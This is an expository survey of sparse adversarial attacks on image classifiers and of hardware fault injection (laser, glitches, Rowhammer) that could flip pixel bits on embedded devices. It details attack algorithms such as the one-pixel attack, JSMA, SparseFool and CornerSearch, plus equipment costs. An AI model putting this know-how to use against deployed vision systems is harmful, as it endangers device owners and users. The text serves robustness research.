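# Sparse adversarial examples and hardware faults that change a few input bits

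## Minimal input changes and hardware faults

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The changed picture looks the same to a person, or nearly the same, but gets a different label. An adversarial example is sparse when the change affects only a few pixels, or only a few of the bits that encode them. Fault injection, an older field of research, means physically disturbing a circuit, for instance with a laser or a jolt to the power supply, so that the circuit stores or computes a wrong value.

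*An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021), from the French research organisation CEA and the engineering school Mines Saint-Etienne, argued that sparse adversarial examples become practical once an attacker can cause faults at chosen places in a chip. A precise fault corrupts very little data, which is all a sparse attack needs. *DeepLaser* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2018) had called faults in a network's input "of little interest", since an attacker can normally alter the input data directly and save the cost of the equipment. Dumont and colleagues had in mind devices that take their input straight from a camera or another sensor, so an attacker has no input file to alter. Whether their argument holds depends on how small a change can fool a model, which researchers usually count in pixels, and on which small changes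 a physical fault can produce, which they usually count in bits.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

A classifier takes an input x, here an image written as a list of numbers, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. In a neural network, these raw scores are called logits, and a final step called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one without changing their order. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the model is wrong when the margin is negative. If a picture of a horse scores 5.2 for "horse", 4.2 for "deer" and less for everything else, the margin is 1.0.

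An attacker who wants the smallest possible change has to solve the minimal-norm problem:

minimise ‖x − x′‖ₚ over x′, subject to x′ ∈ X and M(x′) ≠ M(x)

Here M(x) is the model's label for x, X is the set of valid inputs, and ‖x − x′‖ₚ measures the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′. An ordinary 8-bit image is valid if every value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Any different label satisfies the condition M(x′) ≠ M(x). A targeted attack must produce a particular label, which is harder.

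According to Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in image classifiers, formulated a problem of this kind but found it too difficult to solve directly. They instead minimised a weighted sum of the squared distance and a loss that falls as the model comes closer to giving the label they wanted. They tried different weights to find the closest adversarial example they could.

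The other common formulation fixes the size of the change in advance and looks for the most damaging change within it:

minimise the margin of x′ over x′ ∈ X, subject to ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ k

The attack succeeds if the final margin is below zero. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, write the same problem as maximising a loss, which is the more common notation. The number k is the budget.

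Let d(x) be the true minimal distance of an image x. An attack with budget k can succeed on that image exactly when k is at least d(x). The robust accuracy at budget k, which is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore the share with d(x) greater than k. Suppose five test images have minimal distances of 0, 1, 3, 4 and 12, where the zero is an image that the model already gets wrong. Robust accuracy is then 80% with no attack, 60% at a budget of one, 40% at three and 20% at five. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, because the curves of two models can cross, and a ranking at one budget may reverse at another. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) makes the same case for minimal-norm attacks, since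 the results of one run can be used to compute the accuracy at any budget. The search is harder, however, because a minimal-norm attack must both find a valid adversarial example and reduce the size of its perturbation, as *AttackBench* (2024) explains.

Nobody has a formula for d(x) in a real network. Search methods find an adversarial example whose distance is an upper bound on d(x), as Scionis and colleagues stress. Any error therefore makes the model look more robust than it is. For example, an attack that succeeds with four changes doesn't rule out one that succeeds with three.

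### What counts as small

The distance in these formulas is usually ℓ2, ℓ∞ or ℓ0. For a list of changes v, the general ℓp norm is (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). With p = 2, this is ordinary Euclidean length. As p goes to infinity, the norm approaches ℓ∞, the size of the largest change to any single value. The ℓ0 distance is the number of values that differ. It is still called a norm, although it is not strictly one because doubling every change doesn't change the count.

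The choice of norm leads to very different attacks. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue in every pixel. Suppose the margin is 1.0 and one step of change in any value, in the right direction, lowers it by 0.001. An attacker who minimises ℓ∞ changes every value by one step, which no viewer would notice, and lowers the margin by 3.072, about three times the amount needed. Under ℓ0 this counts as 3,072 changes, the maximum possible. An attacker who minimises ℓ0 instead changes a few values as much as possible. One value can lower the margin by at most 0.255, if it crosses the entire range from 0 to 255, so the attack must change at least four values, and the altered pixels may well be visible. Like ℓ∞, the ℓ2 norm favours spreading the change out, because one step everywhere has a Euclidean length of about 55, while four full-range changes have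 a length of 510.

In an extreme case of a dense attack, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a large image classifier, mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is impossible to detect by eye. At the network's usual input size of 299 by 299 pixels, this can mean altering up to 268,203 bits. The attack works very well if the attacker can upload an image file, but someone flipping bits with a laser has no realistic way to make that many changes.

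Papers on adversarial examples mostly choose a norm to approximate what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm does this best. Work on fault injection chooses ℓ0 to reflect the attacker's effort. Dumont and colleagues prefer it because it matches the practical aim of altering as few values as possible. This difference in purpose matters when sparsity is defined more loosely. Duhme and colleagues disregard tiny changes spread over many pixels, reasoning that nobody can see them. That is sensible for images on a screen, but a fault that changes a value by 1 can take as much effort as one that changes it by 128.

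### Values, pixels and bits

The number of changes to an input can be counted in different ways. The ℓ0 distance, also called the Hamming distance, counts input values, so a colour pixel can contribute up to three, whereas pixel distance counts each altered pixel once, however many of its channels change. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) defends this choice by arguing that the number of altered pixels affects the look of a picture more than the number of altered channels. Recent tests of sparse robustness also count pixels. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), for example, the attacker may change at most k pixels and give each of them any value in the valid range.

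Bit distance is the number of stored bits that differ between two inputs. An unsigned 8-bit value is a sum of powers of two, from 2⁷ = 128 for the top bit down to 2⁰ = 1 for the lowest. For example, 200 is 128 + 64 + 8, or 11001000 in binary. Flipping bit b adds 2ᵇ to the value if the bit was 0 and subtracts 2ᵇ if it was 1. Flipping the top bit therefore changes a pixel by 128, about half its range.

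When a single colour pixel changes from (200, 160, 128) to black, the pixel distance is 1, the ℓ0 distance is 3 and the bit distance is 6, because the three values have three, two and one bits set. In general, the bit distance is between one and eight times the ℓ0 distance. It does not measure visibility. Changing a value from 127 to 128 is invisible but flips all eight bits (01111111 becomes 10000000), while changing it from 0 to 128 flips only one.

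All this assumes that input values are stored as integers. In a floating-point number, flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the value. Breier and colleagues give an example in which one such flip turns 2.43 into 622.08. Camera images normally arrive as 8-bit unsigned integers, so a single flip changes a value by at most 128.

### A worked example

In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, the margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Suppose the margin is 1.0 and only four greyscale pixels affect it. Their values are 200, 160, 128 and 64, and setting each to zero lowers the margin by 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. All four weights are positive, so an attacker lowers the margin by darkening any of these pixels, and lowers it most by setting the pixel to zero.

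The minimal distance is quick to find when it is counted in pixels. The margin starts at 1.0, and no single pixel can lower it by more than 0.7. The two most influential pixels together lower it by 1.1, to −0.1, so the minimal pixel distance is 2.

Counted in bits, each pixel's influence splits up in proportion to the powers of two. The first pixel lowers the margin by 0.7/200 = 0.0035 for each step of darkening, so its top bit is worth 128 × 0.0035 = 0.448. The rest follow in the same way:

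| Pixel value | In binary | Drop in margin at zero | Drop from each flip of a 1 to a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11001000 | 0.7 | 0.448, 0.224, 0.028 |
| 160 | 10100000 | 0.4 | 0.32, 0.08 |
| 128 | 10000000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 01000000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Because the score is linear, the contributions add up, and the best attack flips the bits with the largest contributions first. The top three lower the score by 0.448 + 0.32 + 0.224 = 0.992, which leaves a margin of 0.008, so the model is still right. A fourth flip is necessary, and any of the remaining four would be enough. Flipping the bit worth 0.08 in the second pixel keeps the attack within two pixels and brings the total drop to 1.072. The pixel attack as first stated, which blacks out both pixels completely, takes five flips, one more than necessary.

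An attack limited to faults that force bits to 1 fails, because every useful change in the table turns a 1 into a 0. Forcing bits to 1 can only brighten the pixels and raise the margin, no matter how many bits the attacker can change, even with access to every bit in the image. Faults that force bits to 0 can still make every useful change, so limiting the attacker to them does not weaken the attack.

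A real network has weights of both signs, so an attacker limited to one direction can usually still find useful flips. Real networks are also nonlinear, so the combined effect of two flips can differ from the sum of their separate effects. This is why attacks on real models need search algorithms. The example still shows that the number of changed pixels can differ from the number of faults, and that the number of faults means little without a statement of which faults are possible.

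### From faulty signatures to faulty pixels

That statement is a fault model, a description of which wrong values an attacker can cause, where, and when. The idea comes from work on the security of cryptographic devices, which grew out of experience with accidental faults. According to *The Sorcerer's Apprentice Guide to Fault Attacks* (Bar-El, Choukri and colleagues, 2004), engineers noticed in the 1970s that radioactive particles caused errors in chips, and the aerospace industry worked on the problem for its own electronics.

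Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001), in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, an expanded version of a 1997 conference paper, showed that a hardware fault can reveal an RSA secret key. RSA signatures rely on a public number N that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Many devices compute a signature in two halves, one modulo p and one modulo q, and combine them, because this is about four times faster. If a fault spoils only the half modulo p, the faulty signature agrees with the correct one modulo q but not modulo p. Their difference is therefore a multiple of q but not of p, so the greatest common divisor of that difference and N is q. An attacker can compute this quickly and use q to derive the secret key. One faulty signature is enough, and almost any error that affects only one half will work.

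At the time this was theory. Boneh and colleagues knew of no published physical experiments, and thought that inducing useful faults in smartcards would probably cost more than an attacker could gain. Biham and Shamir had announced an attack on the DES cipher that needed 200 faulty ciphertexts. Anderson and Kuhn's *Improved Differential Fault Analysis* described one that needed fewer than ten, with a kind of fault that attackers had already used on real smartcards. Skorobogatov and Anderson's *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* later reported that light from a $30 second-hand camera flash could set or reset any individual bit in the working memory of a small microcontroller.

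A bit-set fault forces a bit to 1 and has no effect if the bit is already 1. A bit-reset fault forces a bit to 0, and a bit-flip inverts the bit whatever its value. Roscian, Sarafianos and colleagues (2013), in *Fault Model Analysis of Laser-Induced Faults in SRAM Memory Cells*, criticize the literature as imprecise about this distinction. In the memory cells they tested, laser faults were sets and resets, never bit-flips, because laser light upsets a cell through transistors that are "off", and the stored bit determines which transistors those are.

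The top bit of a pixel is 1 only if the value is 128 or more, so resetting it to 0 changes only bright pixels and setting it to 1 changes only dark ones. An attacker who injects faults into a live camera image without knowing its contents will sometimes force a bit to the value it already had.

Faults also differ in how long they last. Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, distinguishes persistent faults, which leave a wrong value in place until something overwrites it or the system restarts, from transient faults, which affect a single execution of an instruction. Some faults are accidental. Schreyer cites a Mozilla engineer's figures for one week in which about 25,000 of 470,000 crash reports were flagged as possible memory bit-flips.

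### How to cause a fault

Digital circuits pass values from one storage element to the next through logic that needs a moment to settle. A voltage glitch briefly lowers the chip's supply voltage, which slows the logic, while a clock glitch makes the next clock tick arrive early. In both cases the second storage element captures a value before it is ready. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces unwanted currents in one region of the chip, often with the same result, and the attacker doesn't have to open the package. A laser can disturb an individual memory cell, but the attacker must open the package to expose the silicon. Rowhammer needs no equipment, only a program that repeatedly accesses the same row of memory, which makes cells in the neighbouring rows lose their charge.

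Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, an introductory survey, collected rough figures for cost and reliability:

| Method | Where it acts | Estimated equipment cost | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitch | The whole chip | $50 to $600 | 1.4% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | One region | $4,000 to over $10,000 | about 2% |
| Laser | Down to one bit | $500 to over $50,000 | about 100% |
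| Rowhammer | Vulnerable cells in nearby memory rows | none given | none given |

The success rates come from separate experiments, so they support little beyond the ranking. A fault can be precise in time without being precise in location. *BarkBeetle* (2025), an attack that steals decision-tree models by inducing faults, uses voltage glitches because they are cheap and the attacker can time them to hit one particular operation. A sparse change to an image also requires precision in location, because the fault must change a specific bit of a specific pixel and leave its neighbours intact.

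*JENGA* (2026) notes that Rowhammer typically affects only some memory cells, though the problem worsens as manufacturers make the cells smaller. The attacker therefore has to place the target data where there is a vulnerable cell.

### Where the image is

The method depends on the type of memory that holds the target. SRAM keeps a bit in a loop of transistors while the power is on. It is fast but takes up a lot of space. DRAM, the main memory of phones, laptops and servers, stores a bit as a small charge that leaks and needs regular refreshing. Rowhammer works on DRAM because it speeds up this leak. Flash keeps its contents without power.

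Small embedded devices often have no DRAM. In *MicroNets*, Banbury, Zhou and colleagues (2020) ran neural networks on microcontrollers that cost $3 to $8 and had 128 to 512 kilobytes of SRAM and 0.5 to 2 megabytes of flash, all on the chip. They stored the weights, the numbers fixed by training, in flash, and the intermediate values, which the network computes anew for each input, in SRAM, since flash cannot hold them. Weights can also go in SRAM, but this made the network only about 1% faster and used up scarce space. *Pex* (2022) describes the same arrangement, in which each layer reads its inputs from SRAM and its parameters from flash. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) shows this arrangement still in use.

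The image is the input to the first layer, so it sits in SRAM when the computation starts. A 32-by-32 colour image takes up 3,072 bytes, or 24,576 bits. The next frame overwrites a corrupted pixel, so the attacker has to inject a new fault for every image. The network reuses its weights for every image, so a lasting change to one would keep doing damage until somebody rewrote the flash. The laser faults that Dumont and colleagues produced in flash were temporary because they altered a value as the processor read it and left the stored copy intact.

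## The one-pixel attack and the first searches for small pixel sets

Ranking pixels by influence works for the linear example above, but not for a real network. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers developed several search methods that find small sets of pixels without trying every combination. The results below are for undefended networks, meaning ones not trained to resist such attacks. Attacks have since become stronger, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* documents, and developers now train some models to resist them.

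### Why exact search fails

Most of this work used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as "horse" and "ship". Each image has 1,024 pixels, so the number of ways to choose five of them is

C(1024, 5) = (1024 × 1023 × 1022 × 1021 × 1020) / 120 ≈ 9.3 × 10¹²

or about 9.3 trillion. Each chosen pixel can then take any of 256³, or about 16.8 million, colours. Suppose the attacker considers only the eight extreme colours, in which every channel is either 0 or 255. There are still 8⁵ = 32,768 ways to colour each set of five pixels, which makes about 3 × 10¹⁷ images in total. A computer that classified a million images per second would need more than 9,000 years. For a single pixel, the same restricted search takes only 8,192 images.

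A cleverer algorithm might avoid trying everything, but probably not for every network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to decide whether flipping at most k input bits can change a model's output. This is easy for a perceptron, a linear classifier with two possible outputs, because the best attack is to flip the most influential bits first, as in the linear example. For networks with several layers of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), the problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

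The proof builds on vertex cover, the known hard problem of finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge in a graph. A small network can represent this problem with one input bit per node and, for each edge between nodes u and v, a unit that computes max(0, 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ). This unit outputs 1 if both bits are 0, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "yes" only if all the units output 0. If every input bit starts at 0, a smallest set of flips that changes the output from "no" to "yes" corresponds to a smallest vertex cover. For a triangle, that takes two flips, because any single node leaves one edge untouched.

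This result concerns the worst case, and a network trained on photographs may be much easier to search than one built to encode a graph problem. Exhaustive search is also feasible when the attacker can flip only one or two bits. An attacker can test each of the 24,576 single flips in a CIFAR-10 image and, with more time, all 302 million pairs. There are about 7 × 10¹⁹ sets of five bits, too many to test this way.

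### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, let the attacker change only one pixel, to any colour. A CIFAR-10 image allows about 17 billion such changes. They searched these changes with differential evolution, a general optimisation method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it by combining them.

Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search begins with 400 candidates at random positions, with colours drawn from a bell curve centred on 128. In each round it creates 400 more. To make one, the algorithm picks three existing candidates at random, takes the first and adds half the difference between the other two. For example, (10, 12, 200, 40, 0), (20, 8, 100, 100, 100) and (14, 10, 60, 20, 80) produce (13, 11, 220, 80, 10).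 (The paper prints a plus sign where the difference should be, but calls this the usual formula for differential evolution, which has a minus.)

The algorithm then makes the proposed change to the image, runs the network on the changed image and reads the class probabilities. If the attacker wants the label "dog", a candidate that gives "dog" a higher probability is better. The algorithm compares each new candidate only with the existing one at the same place in the list and keeps the better of the two. This keeps the population varied, since one good candidate cannot replace all the others. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the search ended after 100 rounds, or sooner if the probability of the target class passed 50%.

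The attacker does not need the network's weights or gradients, but does need its output probabilities, which a device that reports only a label would not reveal. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, the attack took an average of 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations, more than the 8,192 needed to test the eight extreme colours at every pixel. The changes were large, averaging 123 to 145 steps per colour channel out of a possible 255.

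### How often one pixel is enough

Su and colleagues attacked three networks on two versions of CIFAR-10, and a fourth network, AlexNet, on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. These are the success rates when any wrong label would do:

| Test images | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% | not tested |
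| Original CIFAR-10 | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% | not tested |
| ImageNet | not tested | not tested | not tested | 16.04% |

Later papers report different success rates for the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. Dumont and colleagues give around 30%, while the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives 70.97%. The lower figure matches the three networks' average of 29.7% on the original CIFAR-10 images. The higher figure is close to the 68.36% average for the Kaggle version, which Su and colleagues give in their abstract. It presumably comes from an earlier draft of their paper.

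Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, distributed a version of the test set with 300,000 images, some of which are blurred, rotated or clipped, or contain random bad pixels. Networks are less confident about such images, so the predicted labels are easier to change. On this set, Su and colleagues also attacked images that the network had misclassified, treating its prediction as the true label, whereas on the original set they attacked only images that it had classified correctly.

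The right figure is about 30%, because it excludes images that the network already gets wrong, which need no attack. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a follow-up that uses the same search settings, also counts only attacks on correctly classified images.

The ImageNet result is probably an underestimate. Those images had 227 by 227 pixels, about 50 times as many as the CIFAR-10 images, but Su and colleagues did not have time to give the search more evaluations than it had on CIFAR-10. They also tested only 150 ImageNet images.

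Vulnerable pixels are sometimes easy to find. On the Kaggle images, changing random pixels to random colours fooled the all-convolutional network 49.70% of the time, Network in Network 41.72% and VGG16 only 15.57%. The paper reports both that random search used as many evaluations as differential evolution and that it made just 100 attempts per image, so it is unclear how fair the comparison is. If random search made only 100 attempts, it did remarkably well on the first two networks.

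With three pixels, the success rate on the Kaggle images rose to 86.53%. With five it was 86.34%, but the results table lists that figure under a different network, so it doesn't show that the extra pixels were useless. The chance of reaching one particular wrong label rose more steadily, from 19.82% with one pixel to 40.57% with three on the all-convolutional network. Some labels were much easier to reach than others. For example, the attack could often turn a cat into a dog but hardly ever into a car.

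### Growing a set and shrinking one

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute gradients, which show how quickly each output changes as each input value changes. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) had already used them in the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. To reach a target class t by raising input values, the attack gives each value xᵢ the score

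S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

where Fⱼ is the output for class j. The score is set to zero if raising xᵢ would lower the target's output, or would raise the combined output of the other classes. A high score therefore means that one change helps the target and hurts its rivals. A second version of the formula covers values that the attacker should lower.

In the experiments, JSMA changed two pixels at a time, recomputed the gradients and repeated this until the label changed or it reached a limit. On MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, it produced the chosen label 97% of the time and altered an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32. Carlini and Wagner estimated that choosing pixels in pairs takes 2³⁶ operations per step for a 299-by-299 colour image, and found that success fell dramatically when the attack considered pixels one at a time.

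JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds to the set, so a pixel chosen early still counts towards the total even if it later turns out to be unnecessary. Carlini and Wagner instead let an ℓ2 attack change every pixel slightly, which gradient methods do well, and then removed from the set the pixels that mattered least.

To decide which pixel to remove, they multiplied the size of its change, δᵢ, by the gradient gᵢ of the attack's objective at the altered image. The product estimates how much that pixel contributes to the attack. The method finds the pixel with the smallest product, restores its original value, keeps it fixed, and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the rest. It stops when the ℓ2 attack fails. Choosing pixels by the size of their changes alone left 1.5 times as many altered pixels at the end.

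When the target label was random, this method changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 45 and 58 for the better of two versions of JSMA. On ImageNet, where Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA, the method changed an average of 48 out of 89,401 pixels to produce some wrong label.

The final set may not be the smallest that works. Suppose the margin is 1.0 and the three remaining pixels lower it by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. Restoring any one of them makes the attack fail, so the method stops at three. But it may have discarded a pixel that could lower the margin by 0.7 much earlier, when the ℓ2 attack was barely changing it. That pixel and one of the 0.4 pixels would have been enough.

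### Treating the boundary as flat

Carlini and Wagner's method solves a new optimisation problem after every removal. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, avoided much of this work by approximating the network with a linear classifier near the image. The decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, is often nearly flat close to a real image. If it were exactly flat, finding a sparse change would be almost as simple as in the linear example.

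SparseFool first uses a fast ℓ2 attack called DeepFool to find a nearby point x_B on the boundary. It then computes w, the direction perpendicular to the boundary there. The size of wⱼ shows how strongly input value j moves the image towards the boundary. The algorithm takes the value with the largest |wⱼ| and changes it by

|wᵀ(x − x_B)| / |wⱼ|

which is exactly enough to reach a flat boundary. If this would take the value outside its valid range, the algorithm stops at the limit and moves on to the next-largest weight. Once it has reached the flat approximation, it checks the real network. If the label is still the same, it finds a new boundary point and repeats the whole procedure.

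Modas and colleagues first tried a version of DeepFool that ignored the valid range of pixel values. It fooled a VGG-16 network on almost every ImageNet picture by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, but many of those pixels had impossible values. After the researchers clipped them to between 0 and 255, the success rate fell to 13%.

SparseFool minimises the ℓ1 norm, the total size of all the changes, because minimising the number of changed values directly is NP-hard. The two goals can give different answers even when the boundary really is flat. Suppose the margin is 1.0, and value A lowers it by 0.01 per step but can move only 20 steps, while value B lowers it by 0.005 per step and can move 250. SparseFool moves A by all 20 steps, which lowers the margin by 0.2, and then moves B by 160 steps. The total of 180 steps is the smallest possible, but moving B alone by 200 steps would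 change only one value instead of two.

Modas and colleagues compared three attacks on a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10. SparseFool changed a median of 1.07% of the pixels, about 11, and took 0.34 seconds per image. JSMA changed 2.25% and took 6.28 seconds. They ran the third, the one-pixel attack, with more and more pixels until it succeeded, so its reported success rate is 100%. It changed 0.15%, or one to two pixels, but took 102.7 seconds, so they tested it on just 100 images. On MNIST, SparseFool changed fewer pixels than the extended one-pixel attack, 1.66% compared with 9.43%. Images that require many changed pixels are hard for differential evolution because each extra pixel adds several numbers to the search.

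### Testing single pixels, then combining them

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) returned to trial and error and did better than the gradient methods. Its CornerSearch attack tests every pixel in each of the eight colours at the corners of the RGB cube, which takes 8,192 evaluations for a CIFAR-10 image. The attack stops if one of these changes the label. Otherwise, it ranks the single-pixel changes by how much each raises the score of a wrong class relative to the original one.

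It then tries combinations of two pixels, then three, and so on up to a limit. It draws only from the N best single changes, and picks the one ranked i with probability

P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

With N = 100, the top change is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the last. The number of possible five-change combinations falls from about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 75 million, and CornerSearch samples only a few thousand of these. The method assumes that changes that work well alone tend to work well together, but because it samples randomly, it doesn't depend completely on the ranking. It needs the network's scores but not its gradients.

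Croce and Hein ran the attacks on the same Network in Network model with 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Attack | Success rate | Median pixels changed | Mean pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 100% | 47 | 54.5 |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack | 100% | 11 | 16.55 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 12 | 16.10 |
| CornerSearch, limited to 50 pixels | 99.56% | 2 | 2.75 |

The slightly lower success rate doesn't explain a gap this large. CornerSearch took 3.6 seconds per image, compared with 1.0 for SparseFool and 283 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. It scales badly because its first step tests every pixel. On larger ImageNet pictures, it took about 16 minutes per image, compared with 17 seconds for SparseFool. It still needed half as many pixels as SparseFool at the median.

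Dumont and colleagues credit Croce and Hein with a success rate of more than 95% on CIFAR-10 with at most 10 changed pixels. The figure comes from a separate experiment on a different network, which classified 88.38% of the test images correctly without an attack. With a budget of 10 pixels, CornerSearch reduced the network's robust accuracy to 2.2% on a sample of 500 images. The attack therefore succeeded on about 97.5% of the images that the network would otherwise have classified correctly, which confirms the claim of more than 95%.

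With the same network and the same budget, SparseFool left a robust accuracy of 57.0%. The network almost never withstands changes to 10 pixels, but a test with SparseFool alone would have suggested that it usually does.

Croce and Hein also traced how such a small change spreads through the network. On average, their adversarial examples differed from the originals in 0.21% of the input values but in 19.45% of the values in the last hidden layer. Each layer combines values from the one before, so a few altered pixels affect more and more values, and the differences also grow larger.

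All these attacks are measured by the number of pixels they change, and none limits the number of bits. If a channel's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 255, moving it to 0 or 255 flips four of its eight bits on average. Changing all three channels of a pixel this way therefore flips about 12 bits, and a typical two-pixel CornerSearch result flips about 24. Many of those flips may be unnecessary, so Dumont and colleagues proposed using the one-pixel attack or CornerSearch only to find sensitive pixels, and then testing the bits of those pixels separately.

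## Why eleven pixels suffice on MNIST

The search methods show that changing a few pixels can change a network's label, but they don't explain why such small sets of pixels exist. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argued on geometric grounds that a ReLU network with m classes should have targeted adversarial examples at an ℓ0 distance of about m, whatever the network's depth and the attacker's target class. For the ten digits of MNIST, that means changing about ten of the 784 pixels. The argument relies heavily on letting an altered pixel take any real value, including values that no image file can hold.

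### Crossing hyperplanes

The argument starts with hyperplanes, which are simpler than a network. A hyperplane is the set of inputs for which a given weighted sum of the input values, plus a constant, equals zero. It cuts the input space in two, and m hyperplanes cut it into many cells, each of which can have its own label. Let M be the matrix whose m rows hold the weights of the sums, and let b be the vector of constants. The signs of the m entries of Mx + b then identify the cell that contains x. Each column of M corresponds to one input value and lists how much each sum changes when that value rises by one.

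The paper's first theorem states that k changes are enough for an attacker to reach the cell with sign pattern S from any starting point, if some combination of at most k columns of M has that sign pattern.

The proof is short. Let d be a list of changes with at most k non-zero entries, chosen so that Md has the signs in S. The attacker moves from x to x + c·d, where c is a positive number. Then

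M(x + c·d) + b = (Mx + b) + c·Md

The part in brackets on the right stays the same while the last term grows with c. Once c is large enough, the last term determines every sign, and the new point is in the target cell. This point differs from x in at most k values, however large c is.

For example, suppose two sums are currently 5 and −3, and the target cell has the signs (−, +). If raising one input value by a single step changes the sums by −0.01 and +0.02, then raising it by 501 steps brings them to −0.01 and 7.02, so changing that one input is enough to reach the target cell. An 8-bit pixel, however, has only 255 steps in its range.

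The theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable combination of columns exists. Shamir and colleagues give a case in which every value is below 1 in the first cell and above 2 in the second, so the attacker has to change all n values. But defining those two cells takes 2n hyperplanes, and the paper focuses on small numbers of hyperplanes with random weights.

### One coordinate or two

Suppose every entry of M is equally likely to be positive or negative. There are 2^m possible sign patterns, so a given column has the right one with probability 1/2^m. A column with exactly the opposite signs also works, because the attacker can lower the input value instead of raising it. A single change is therefore likely to be enough when n exceeds 2^m. With 20 hyperplanes, this takes about a million input values.

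Two changes need far fewer. Take two columns g and h and combine them as u·g + v·h. The sign of row i switches where u·gᵢ + v·hᵢ = 0, which is a straight line through the origin if u and v are the axes of a graph. The m rows give m such lines, which divide the graph into 2m wedges, each with its own sign pattern. Every pair of columns therefore reaches 2m patterns. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so together they reach about n²m patterns, counting repeats. This equals 2^m when

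n ≈ √(2^m / m)

For m = 20 the formula gives 229, and Shamir and colleagues used 250 in their test. With 250, there are 31,125 pairs with 40 patterns each, for a total of 1,245,000 patterns and 1,048,576 possible targets. If the patterns were independent, they would cover about 70% of the targets, but in the experiment they covered about 35%. One reason is that many pairs share patterns. All 249 pairs containing g include the pattern of g, and the wedges next to it can differ from that pattern in only one sign.

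Shamir and colleagues call their estimate "an excellent approximation", although it is off by a factor of two. But coverage rises quickly towards 100% as n increases, and even an MNIST image has 784 values. With three changes, each set of columns reaches 382 patterns, and by the same rough count, only about 27 input values are needed.

### Following a path through a network

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, the outputs are a linear function of the input, and each switch brings in a new linear function. From here on, m is the number of classes, and therefore of outputs, and no longer the number of hyperplanes. The attack works as follows:

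1. Take the image x and any image y that already has the label the attacker wants. The two can differ in every pixel.
2. Draw a straight line from x to y and record the network's m outputs along it. They form a path of straight segments from the scores of x to the scores of y.
3. Choose m input values and keep all the others fixed. Near the current image, an m-by-m matrix describes how these m values affect the m outputs. If the matrix has an inverse, the inverse gives the changes that move the outputs along the recorded path.
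4. Continue until the path bends or a ReLU switches, compute the new matrix, and repeat until the outputs equal those of y.

The final image has exactly the same scores as y, so it gets the same label, but it differs from x in at most m values. The path may take thousands of steps, but ℓ0 counts each changed pixel once, however many times it changes. Under ℓ2 the changes could add up to a long distance, so the argument does not apply.

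### Where the path gets stuck

One obstacle is what Shamir and colleagues call a reflection. For example, a network might have a single output, |a| + b, where a starts at 2 and b at 0, and the attacker might want an output of −1. If only a can change, lowering it reduces the output until a reaches zero, after which the output rises again. The change computed from the inverse matrix lowers a when a is positive and raises it when a is negative, so the path cannot continue.

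Freeing one more value removes this obstacle. The attacker can lower a slightly below zero and lower b by more, so the output keeps falling. In general, with m outputs and m + 1 free values, a line of inputs produces the next output on the path. Part of that line normally lies beyond the ReLU boundary, and the improved algorithm moves toward a random point there. MNIST has ten outputs, so the prediction is eleven pixels.

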